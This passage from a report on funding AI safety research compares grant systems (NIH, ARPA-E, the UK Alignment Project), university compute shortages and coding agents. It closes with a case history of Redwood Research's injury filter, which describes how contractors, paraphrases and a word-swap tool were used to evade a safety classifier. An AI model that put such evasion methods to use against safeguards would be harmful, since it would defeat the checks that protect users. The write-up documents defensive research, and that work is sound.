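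Novelty also differs from risk, since a team can take a big risk with a familiar idea, as many engineering projects do. *Peer review* (2022) examined risk more directly in an experiment with mock reviews. It varied the risks and weaknesses listed by a fictional first reviewer and asked real reviewers to score the proposal. The listed risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. No funding was at stake, though, and reviewers may notice risks more in a written list than in a proposal.

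Azoulay and Greenblatt studied real decisions on a huge scale. They took 103,164 periods of funding under R01 and equivalent NIH grants between 1980 and 2015, and checked whether riskier grants were less likely to win renewal. As no single measure of risk seemed adequate, they used four and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the investigator, the institution and the grant:

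| What counted as risky | Drop in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with extreme results, either hits or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Papers that displaced earlier work | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A move away from the investigator's previous subject | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Distance from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The penalty for novelty was larger for new investigators, who also have the most to lose. Yet novel grants were renewed more often than others, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 experiment. This may be because the novel idea in a first proposal might still fail, whereas at renewal the committee can already see its results. In any case, the common claim that peer review is biased against novelty is too broad.

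These associations have several possible explanations. Azoulay and Greenblatt judged risk from the papers that each grant produced, so it is hard to tell whether committees punished risk or failure. The researchers also had records only of successful applications. A scientist who moved to a new subject may have applied for a new grant instead of a renewal, which would look like a penalty for changing direction. But projects that seemed too risky to get a first grant are missing from the data, so the true penalty could be larger.

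Some risky projects deserve to end, so a lower renewal rate for risky work isn't necessarily a mistake. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that, among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. This could be because committees held risky grants to a higher standard and rejected some that were as good as the safe ones they renewed. But it could also happen under a fair standard if risky work produces more valuable results when it succeeds.

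Part of the problem may lie in how agencies combine scores. Suppose three reviewers give the checker 5, 5 and 2 out of 5, and another project 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, so an agency that looks only at averages treats them as equal, even though two reviewers think the checker is outstanding. If one of those two had given it a 4, it would have ranked behind the other project. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), an experiment with hypothetical choices, found that biomedical researchers, unlike the agencies, looked beyond the average and counted disagreement in a proposal's favour. Averaging may therefore make funding decisions more conservative than the reviewers are.

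The mix of reviewers also seems to matter. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a study in which 354 people assessed 101 designs from a NASA competition for a robotic arm. It concludes that using evaluators with different kinds of expertise helps an organisation recognise promising inventions. Robotics is closer to building AI tools than hormone research is, although judging a finished design is easier than judging a plan for three years of work.

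### Programme directors at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, collects outside reviews of applications but lets its programme directors ignore them. Researchers can use the reviews to see which projects a conventional agency would have chosen from the same applications. The directors are technical experts who serve for about three years, and Britain's ARIA uses a version of this arrangement.

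For *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) obtained the agency's internal records of 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which directors selected 31%. They ranked each programme's proposals by average score and drew a line after as many proposals as the director had funded. In one battery programme with 74 proposals and nine awards, for example, the line fell after the ninth-highest score. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% came from below the line.

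Directors still gave some weight to reviewers' scores. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. When two proposals had the same average, directors tended to prefer the one on which reviewers disagreed. A very high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, while a very low score from another did little harm. So the checker with scores of 5, 5 and 2 would have had a better chance at ARPA-E than the project with three 4s.

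The projects with review scores below the cutoff did about as well as the others in papers, patents and signs of commercial progress. This is good evidence that a funder can give one person a lot of discretion without an obvious short-term loss, but it doesn't show that directors choose better than reviewers, because nobody knows what the high-scoring rejected proposals would have achieved. If review scores barely predict success, almost any sensible way of choosing would give similar results. Five or six years is also too short to detect the rare breakthrough that ARPA-E exists to fund. The paper discloses that Kearney invests for a venture firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

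ARPA-E reviewers who called a proposal "risky" in their written reviews gave higher scores, on average, than those who didn't, while reviewers who used the word "unrealistic" tended to give lower ones. ARPA-E says openly that it wants risky projects, which may have influenced its reviewers. This result differs from that of the mock-review experiment and suggests that a funder can change how experts treat risk by being clear about what it wants.

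Directors can also extend a project, cut its budget or end it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that directors changed projects often, especially their timetables, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced less in the short term than uncut projects of the same final size.

Goldstein and Kearney see this as a way to manage risk across a portfolio, since a funder that can stop weak projects can take on more uncertain ones. That is plausible, but cutting the projects may have contributed to their poor results. Unlike a team that planned a short project, a team that loses a year halfway through has to abandon work it has already begun. The finding doesn't distinguish between directors recognising failure early and causing some of it.

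Although ARPA-E terminated some projects, the average project in the 2024 dataset lasted 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2, and its budget rose from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. Manso worried that the threat of termination makes people play safe, but at ARPA-E the chance of extra time may have mattered about as much to a team in trouble. None of these studies measured whether the threat changed what teams tried, which is what designers of go/no-go points would most like to know.

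The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an official evaluation, named empowered programme directors and active management among the agency's defining features. It also found a culture in which staff openly criticise each other's ideas, and several former directors said that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The assessment added that these features don't ensure success and that an agency could succeed without them. This caution is sensible, because an agency's culture is hard to copy and studying a single agency can't establish which of its features are necessary.

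### The start-ups that ARPA-E funded

Start-ups allow a more demanding test, because analysts can compare companies that won ARPA-E money with companies that nearly did. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 young companies that won awards in 2010, the agency's first year of funding. They compared them with rejected applicants that ARPA-E had publicly encouraged, start-ups funded by another energy-department office, and other clean-energy start-ups. The full dataset had 1,287 companies.

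The ARPA-E companies went on to file about twice as many successful patent applications as similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjustment for age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier investment. Rejected applicants had no such advantage, so the type of company that applies to ARPA-E doesn't explain the difference. Companies funded by the other office had no such advantage either, so government money alone doesn't explain it.

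The ARPA-E companies were no more likely than other clean-energy start-ups to survive, be sold or list on a stock exchange, and the study did not detect that they raised more venture capital. But with only 25 companies, the estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that similar companies raised, so the effect could be anything from a mild disadvantage to a very large benefit. Hart and Kearney (2017), in *ARPA-E*, had reported that the agency's companies raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups.

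Applicants that ARPA-E rejected did far worse, and raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of other start-ups. The awards may not explain this difference, because the winners were stronger to begin with. In 2010, 56% of them already had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this, but say they still can't tell whether ARPA-E improved its companies or picked better ones.

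Patents are an awkward measure here as well, because ARPA-E celebrates them and its directors have enough power over a project to encourage a company to file more. Some of the doubling could be the multitask problem again. The sample also leaves out part of the agency's work. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study had missed companies that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored.

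The business results may matter less to an AI safety funder than they did in Washington. A safety tool can be valuable even if its maker never goes public, and a team that gives the tool away may choose not to patent it. The more relevant finding is that technical success didn't clearly lead to a stronger business, even in an industry with customers. An FRO or start-up that builds a working checker may therefore need a separate plan for who will pay to maintain it.

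### Slow recognition and large teams

Most of these studies judge research within a few years of the funding, which could be a serious mistake for unusual work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tracked citations to papers from 2001 for well over a decade. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields.

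Highly novel papers had less impact at first and more later, according to Nesvisky's (2016) summary of the working paper. Their impact also varied more, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A committee that reviews a grant after three years would see the early citations and miss the later ones. The study shows that anyone who relies on early citations will undervalue this sort of research, though it doesn't show that committees make this error.

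The combination of journals a paper cites is only a rough sign of a new idea, and a citation is only a rough sign of influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed about 9,000 academics and found that more than half of the papers respondents had cited had only a minor influence on them. Software does even worse by these measures, because an engineer can build a new kind of checker from well-known methods, and its users may never cite a paper about it.

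The research on team size has a similar problem. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. For each paper, they considered later papers of three types. Let *a* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The disruption score is

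*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

*D* runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 20 cite only its references, *D* is 0.4. A high score is meant to show that the paper made people stop looking at earlier work.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that smaller teams had higher disruption scores. As teams grew from one to 50 members, scores fell by about 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software projects. The pattern persisted when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so differences in who joins large teams don't fully explain it. Some readers took this as a reason to fund small groups.

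That conclusion would be strange for high-risk engineering research, because a low disruption score can mean that a team made somebody else's idea work. The Nobel-winning experiment that created a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter theorists had predicted decades earlier, scores very low because papers that cite it usually cite the earlier work too. The three-year checker would probably also score low if it turned a known mathematical method into something people could run. Wu, Wang and Evans themselves argued that science needs both small and large teams.

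Later work has also cast doubt on the measure. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed that longer reference lists push *D* down, because the more papers an article cites, the more likely a later paper is to share one of those references. Once they allowed for this and other factors, the link between team size and disruption became very small, and for teams of eight or more it turned slightly positive. The original result is therefore a poor reason to prefer a team of two to a team of ten.

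### What the theory still lacks

The best-supported part of the theory is that scientists with long, flexible support do different and often better work than similar scientists on project grants. The HHMI study is evidence for that kind of support as a whole. Nobody has shown the distinctive claim in Manso's model, that tolerating early failure and rewarding later success works better than the same money without those terms. His laboratory experiment with Ederer comes closer to testing this directly, but its participants weren't running research teams.

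The evidence that risky work makes renewal harder is also fairly good, although it doesn't establish the cause. Other mechanisms have hardly been studied. The studies don't test whether engineers would maintain tools better if their employer stopped counting papers, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies, or whether funders become more forgiving when they can watch a team's effort. ARPA-E's directors do follow projects closely, which would fit Gross and Bergstrom's account, but they also choose the projects and control the money.

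Agencies could run some of these tests fairly easily. Azoulay (2023) proposed four randomised trials of changes to NIH peer review, aimed at reducing or reversing the penalty for risk. A safety funder that already receives hundreds of applications could run a small trial of its own, for example by randomly assigning borderline applicants either a three-year award or a one-year award with a chance of renewal. The interesting differences between the two groups might take five years to appear.

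HHMI mostly leaves its scientists alone, while ARPA-E's directors set technical targets and intervene. Both accept uncertain work at the start, and neither relies on reviewers' average score for a fixed project. But the evidence gives no reason to think the two approaches suit the same people. An excellent biologist may know better than any funder which question to pursue next, whereas a team building one part of a battery may need someone to tell it that the other parts have changed.

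### Why the results may not carry over to AI

HHMI investigators and ARPA-E companies work on things, such as proteins and battery materials, that don't change while they are being studied. An AI safety team may begin work on one model design and finish after developers have moved to another. If developers replaced half of the remaining designs a tool could handle each year, and the tool took three years to build, only an eighth (0.5³) of the designs it was meant for would still be in use when it was finished.

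That figure is only an illustration, and some work lasts much longer. A good method for organising thousands of human judgements, or software that runs tests across many machines, may remain useful through several changes of model. Still, the risk of work becoming obsolete makes long funding more attractive, because a team has time to get a difficult method working and to move to new models when necessary. It also makes long funding more dangerous, because a project with a fixed specification may deliver what it promised after people have stopped needing it. For AI, the freedom to change course probably matters more than the length of the contract.

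ARPA-E's power to redirect projects looks useful for the same reason, provided the programme director keeps up with the field. This is hard when the most advanced models are inside companies. A battery expert can buy a competitor's product and take it apart, but a public funder may have no comparable access to an unreleased AI system.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission on technologies at an early stage of improvement, in fields where the existing system of innovation works badly. Parts of AI safety fit that description quite well. But clean energy had too little private investment in difficult hardware, while AI companies have plenty of money and employ many of the people a public programme would want to hire. Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that there was "no evidence to suggest" the model would work well for general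 science funding. AI safety is narrower than general science, but nobody has yet compared the ARPA model with other funding models there either.

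## Universities: measured shortages of computing power and engineers, and grants meant to fill them

AI companies have been pulling ahead of universities in staff and computing power for about twenty years. In 2004, 21% of North American computer science PhDs who specialised in AI took jobs in industry. By 2020 almost 70% did, and companies were hiring AI professors away from universities at eight times the rate of 2006. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then their image-recognition models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones.

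The newest counts are similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, a university produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations, so the list isn't a complete count. It also measures only who trains new models, while the team building the three-year checker mainly needs to examine existing ones.

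The figures on people have moved the other way. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada grew 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that these graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry. If that lasts, universities may have a greater shortage of engineers than of researchers. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), experts on university teaching complained that industry often poaches skilled IT staff. Some departments then depend on one person to look after their machines, or on a professor who does it unpaid. Pay is presumably a large part of why staff leave, but good comparisons of engineers' salaries are hard to find.

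### Four chips for a few days

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey that asked academics what hardware they could use for a single experiment. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for days at a time. The better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so researchers unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to respond.

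Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how much good engineering could speed up training on limited hardware. Pythia-1B, a small language model, was originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s, a common data-centre chip, the same training would take 41 days with default settings. By searching through combinations of methods that save memory and speed up the arithmetic, the researchers cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. The shortages of hardware and engineers therefore make each other worse, because a group without anyone who knows which methods to try would wait more than twice as long for the same result on the same machines.

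The hardware gap is also growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that the capacity of American university clusters grows by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply university capacity by 2.3 and industrial capacity by 18.

It is less clear how much the shortage of computing power harms the research academics publish. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing attracted more citations, but computing had no strong correlation with whether the authors worked in a university or a company. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading conferences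 on language processing, casts more doubt on the value of extra computing, as its title suggests.

These results are reassuring only about papers that were written. Academics choose projects to suit the hardware they have, so an experiment that needed 500 GPUs would not be run and would not appear in the results as a paper with few citations. Most of Khandelwal's respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they could.

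### Which safety research needs the hardware

A good deal of safety research needs almost no computing power. A researcher needs only a laptop to prove a theorem about what an overseer can learn from an untrustworthy system, or to model the incentives of the people who deploy it. Researchers can test how a company's chatbot behaves by paying for access, without owning any chips, although millions of trials can become expensive.

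Studying the inside of a model requires enough memory to hold it. If each parameter (a value that the model learns in training) takes up two bytes, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes. That fits on an RTX 3090, a desktop chip that cost $1,300 in 2024. Four 80-gigabyte A100s can hold at most 160 billion parameters, with no room left for calculations. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest models whose sizes are still disclosed, needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 of those A100s, just to hold it. Compression can reduce these numbers, but 41% of Khandelwal's respondents had a cluster that couldn't combine several machines for one job, which limits each job to the chips in one machine.

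A university group could therefore probably write the checker and get it working on small models, but would have trouble testing it on the much larger models that companies sell. A group that can't afford such tests may spend three years on a method it could have abandoned after one.

More chips would solve only part of this problem. Companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs but not see the model's internals. A professor with a thousand GPUs still couldn't run the checker on those internals without the company's permission. Developers also did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models.

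### Public computers for academics

Several governments have tried to close the hardware gap by sharing large computers among universities. The main American scheme is ACCESS, through which NSF gives researchers time on national machines. Small requests get quick approval, while large ones go through competitive review. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a newer scheme, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

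Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities were about 71% of the users of the shared national machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. That may be the right outcome if those universities have the most demanding projects. But computer time may go mainly to groups that already have engineers, because a group needs skilled people to write a convincing request and run the jobs.

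Both American schemes are changing. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version of NAIRR. That money is for operating the resource, not buying chips. If it were spent on chips, it would buy fewer than 1,200 H100s, which are faster than A100s, at the price Khandelwal and colleagues give of $60,000 for a machine with two. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

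One of Khandelwal's respondents described a Swiss initiative with 10,000 H100 GPUs for the country's universities. In Canada, demand for GPUs on the national academic platform grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of demand in the later years of that decade.

### Do coding agents replace the engineers?

AI coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, might make the shortage of engineers matter much less. If one doctoral student with a few agents can do what used to take a team, the checker no longer needs six people, and it matters less that universities pay badly and lose staff. This is a serious objection to the argument for special institutions, which depends on engineering being scarce and expensive.

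*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per developer roughly doubled, and AI came to write about 90% of them. Across the company, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The company coped mostly by letting changes bypass human reviewers.

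The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so the code did not visibly get worse. This is good news for ordinary business software but weaker evidence for a safety tool, because developers undo a change only when they notice something wrong. A bug that makes a safety checker approve unsafe models causes no crashes or customer complaints, so the team may find out only after other people have relied on the results. Such a tool needs slow, skeptical review, which was scarce at this company.

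The team could also hand the reviewing to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that using AI for review did not appear to remove the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. The paper notes that this may be because developers with too much to review are the ones who turn to AI for help. An agent that reviews well would still be very useful to a small academic group, which often has nobody else who understands the code.

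Finished software has grown much less than code. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on work by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let *f* be the share of the work on a release that consists of coding, and suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. Releases then rise by a factor of

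1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when *f* is about 0.36. If coding then became instantaneous, releases would rise by only about 56%, because deciding what to build, testing it and getting it to users would take as long as before. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and developers may have put some of the extra code into bigger releases. The economists expect better AI to ease the other bottlenecks eventually.

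Suppose that, without agents, the checker would have taken six engineers three years, or 18 engineer-years. If agents raise output by 30%, it takes about 14 engineer-years, and if they double output, it takes nine. Both are too much work for one student, but nine engineer-years is much easier to fund than 18. An agent that can read the whole code base may also help a new student understand it when her predecessor leaves after three years.

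Agents also cost money to run, and most academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for renting computers. A group that replaces an engineer with agents needs a funder willing to pay for the agents instead of a salary. Companies can use the same agents, so a university won't catch up with them this way. But the checker's team only has to finish while the tool is still useful, and agents make that more likely.

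### The Alignment Project

The largest attempt to give academics money, computing and technical help together is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The project funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, known as alignment, and on keeping control of systems that don't. It began with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners raised this to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's participation raises a question of independence.

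Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing credits, and DIGIT reported that the project had up to £5 million for these at its launch. AISI assigns each promising applicant a "research sponsor", a specialist who helps to improve the proposal and can advise the team later. This is useful for a mathematician or an economist who has never worked on AI safety. For-profit companies can also apply, but may receive an equity investment instead of a grant.

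Selection has two stages. Applicants first submit a short form, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. More than 800 applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, who then had about a month to write a full proposal with their sponsors. A separate panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, so that nobody judged one they had helped to write. Sixty projects won grants, and Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that they came from eight countries.

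At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project therefore succeeded. NSF's success rate across all fields fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Allen and Taufer. At these rates, an average applicant would have to submit about five proposals to win one NSF grant and about 13 to win one from the Alignment Project. Allen and Taufer point out that universities are not reimbursed for the time their staff spend on unsuccessful proposals. The Alignment Project's short first form reduces that time, since only one applicant in eight had to write the long version.

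The AI Security Institute (AISI) judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether somebody could use the output) and the team's capacity to deliver. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a proposal had to pass all five. ARPA-E's directors, as described earlier, could back a proposal that one reviewer disliked. Requiring a pass on every criterion makes this harder, because a firm doubt about feasibility can be enough to reject the checker, however valuable it would be. Much depends on how the panel interprets "feasibility". AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for a realistic plan that takes account of its risks, which an ambitious team could supply.

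Some of the conditions suit engineering well. The project accepts code, prototypes and services as final products, along with papers. It covers all eligible costs, including the wages of anyone who works directly on the project, and the recipient keeps the intellectual property. Other conditions suit it badly:

- The recommended length is four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, and six to 24 months for the fund in general. AISI says the shorter range is not a strict limit.
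- The project pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit with six salaries to pay may not be able to.
- Teams can't spend the grant on equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, or on training their members.
- If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless the team has valid reasons.
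- If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

The refund rule probably wouldn't apply to a team that did the promised work and found that its method failed. The limit on grant length is a bigger problem. A professor who starts advertising for an engineer when a six-month grant begins might not have anyone in the job until the grant is half over. AISI let applicants build recruitment time into their plans, but good engineers may still hesitate to leave a permanent job for a post that ends so soon.

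The projects AISI highlighted are varied. LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford's department of management science and engineering also announced grants to its own staff for a mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system and for research on the data that agents need to reflect human preferences honestly. The economics and mathematics projects suit a university well. LawZero, whose system looks more like high-risk engineering research, is an independent nonprofit.

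It is too early to judge the results. AISI planned to choose the winners in November 2025, so a 24-month grant won't end until late 2027 at the earliest. Continued funding is uncertain. When AISI announced the winners, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. It later wrote on its web page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That could pay for several more rounds if AISI chose to spend it that way, but a professor can't hire engineers on the possibility of a grant.

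### What £1 million buys

A grant has to cover more than an engineer's salary. Suppose tax and pension contributions add 30% to the salary, and overheads such as rent and administration add 25% to that total. Each engineer then costs 1.625 times their salary. Suppose also that the whole £1 million is spent on engineers, with computing supplied separately as credits. The three assumed salaries below represent a university post, a job at a well-paying nonprofit and a job at an AI company.

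| Salary | Cost per engineer-year | Engineer-years for £1m | How long a team of six lasts | Cost of 18 engineer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £55,000 | £89,375 | 11.2 | 22 months | £1.6m |
| £100,000 | £162,500 | 6.2 | 12 months | £2.9m |
| £250,000 | £406,250 | 2.5 | 5 months | £7.3m |

The largest normal award would pay for nearly two years of the checker team at university salaries, if the professor could find six good engineers who would accept that pay. At nonprofit salaries, it would pay for one year. Most winners get much less than £1 million. The average is £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects), which buys five engineer-years at the lowest salary and fewer than three at the middle one.

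If coding agents double engineers' output, one award can cover the checker, which would take nine engineer-years and cost about £800,000 at university salaries, excluding the cost of the agents. If they raise output by only 30%, the checker would cost about £1.2 million, more than one award provides. At nonprofit salaries, one award is too small in either case. The case for funding such projects through ordinary university grants therefore depends on agents working well and engineers accepting academic pay. A team that is wrong about either will run out of money before finishing the software.

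An award of this size suits many other projects. It could pay a professor's group to design a new method and show that it works on small models, or two engineers to turn an existing method into a usable tool within two years. It could also pay for the first year of the checker, after which another funder would have to take over. It could not support a stable team that builds something large, discovers in the second year that the approach is wrong, and still has time to try another. Manso's model suggests that much of the value of exploration lies in this second attempt.

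### Smaller and larger grants

The AI Security Institute's other grants are smaller. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund with awards of £50,000 to £200,000 and an earlier scheme that supported 20 projects on the wider social risks of AI. At the middle salary above, £200,000 pays for one engineer for about 15 months.

In the United States, NSF launched a programme specifically for AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023, before the Alignment Project existed. The programme used money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to give academic researchers conventional project grants. This let a private donor use NSF's peer review and its links with universities. NSF's X-Labs, by contrast, funds independent teams on a far larger scale.

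NSF also pays for research centres that make grants. With the National Institute of Standards and Technology, it gave $20 million to TRAILS, a consortium of four universities that studies trustworthy AI. In its latest round, TRAILS gave five teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). The awards are partly meant to help researchers produce early results and then compete for bigger grants. Such money can start a collaboration, but it creates the same pressure for quick results as the NIH's small exploratory grants.

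Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder and a partner in the Alignment Project, comes closest to providing the sums that a long engineering project needs. By mid-2025 its safety programme had given more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of a little under $400,000 each. Its 2026 call, Science of Trustworthy AI, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, both for one to three years, with decisions due in the summer of 2026. Applicants could request money for computing or time on the funder's own machines (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*). One of the programme's aims is to explain why AI systems still learn goals that fail in new situations, despite developers' safety measures.

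Under the same assumptions about extra costs, an engineer with a $120,000 salary costs $195,000 a year, and six cost $3.5 million over three years. A top-tier grant could pay for that and leave $1.5 million for computing, coding agents and the professor's own time. At salaries of $200,000, six engineers would cost $5.9 million, but five would cost $4.9 million. So a university could build the checker with a single project grant from Schmidt Sciences' top tier. After the grant ended in three years, somebody else would have to pay for maintenance.

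## Nonprofit laboratories funded by philanthropists: case histories

A nonprofit laboratory with a generous donor can avoid many of the problems an assistant professor faces. It can hire experienced engineers on salary, pay them more than a university would, and let them go a year or two without publishing a paper. Redwood Research, which started in 2021 and soon received $10 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had all of these advantages. Its first big project was a filter meant to catch injuries in fiction. The team fell well short of its goal and then publicly explained what it thought it had done wrong, so readers can learn more from this case than from most about how such a laboratory works.

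### The injury filter

The idea came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on Redwood's board. Redwood paid for the work from its own funds, so nobody had to write a proposal for outside reviewers. The team wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, would never describe an injury. They believed this would be the first demonstration that a trained system could avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

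The generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate exceeded a set limit, the filter discarded the sentence and the generator tried again. To choose the limit, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to compare filtered stories with unfiltered ones, and made the filter as strict as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. At the final limit, about 0.2%, the filter also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this did little harm because the generator could always write another.

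The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but got a low score. Then GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors used the interface that suggested word swaps and highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Each version of the classifier trained on 166,210 labelled passages, with attacks replacing ordinary stories, so a later version couldn't do better just because it had trained on more text.

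| Training data | Attacks added | Injuries missed in ordinary text | Harmless passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | none | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| Plus attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| Plus attacks written with the interface | 4,904 | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The test set contained 100,033 passages, each labelled by at least two people. About one in 41 (2,447 in all) described an injury, compared with only about one in 37,000 of the passages that the final filter let through. The first classifier did just as well without training on any attacks, so the strict limit must account for nearly all of the improvement. Even 200,000 human judgements were too few to rank the four versions, because a filter that misses two of 2,447 injuries could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

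Adversarial training did slow deliberate attacks, doubling the time contractors needed with the interface and raising the average from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

### What the team thought had gone wrong

After finishing the paper, a team member used the interface for about 40 minutes to find a passage that the classifier missed, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. Three rounds of attacks had therefore not removed even the most blatant kind of failure.

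The team blamed several of its own decisions. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. They wrote few examples of unambiguous injuries described in ways that were hard to detect. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last round of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same simple tricks. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack instead of getting better at detecting injuries.

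The choice of task also caused problems. A small classifier could miss an injury simply because it didn't understand the sentence. A bigger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but using one would have taught the team little about controlling a system that is dangerous because it is so capable.

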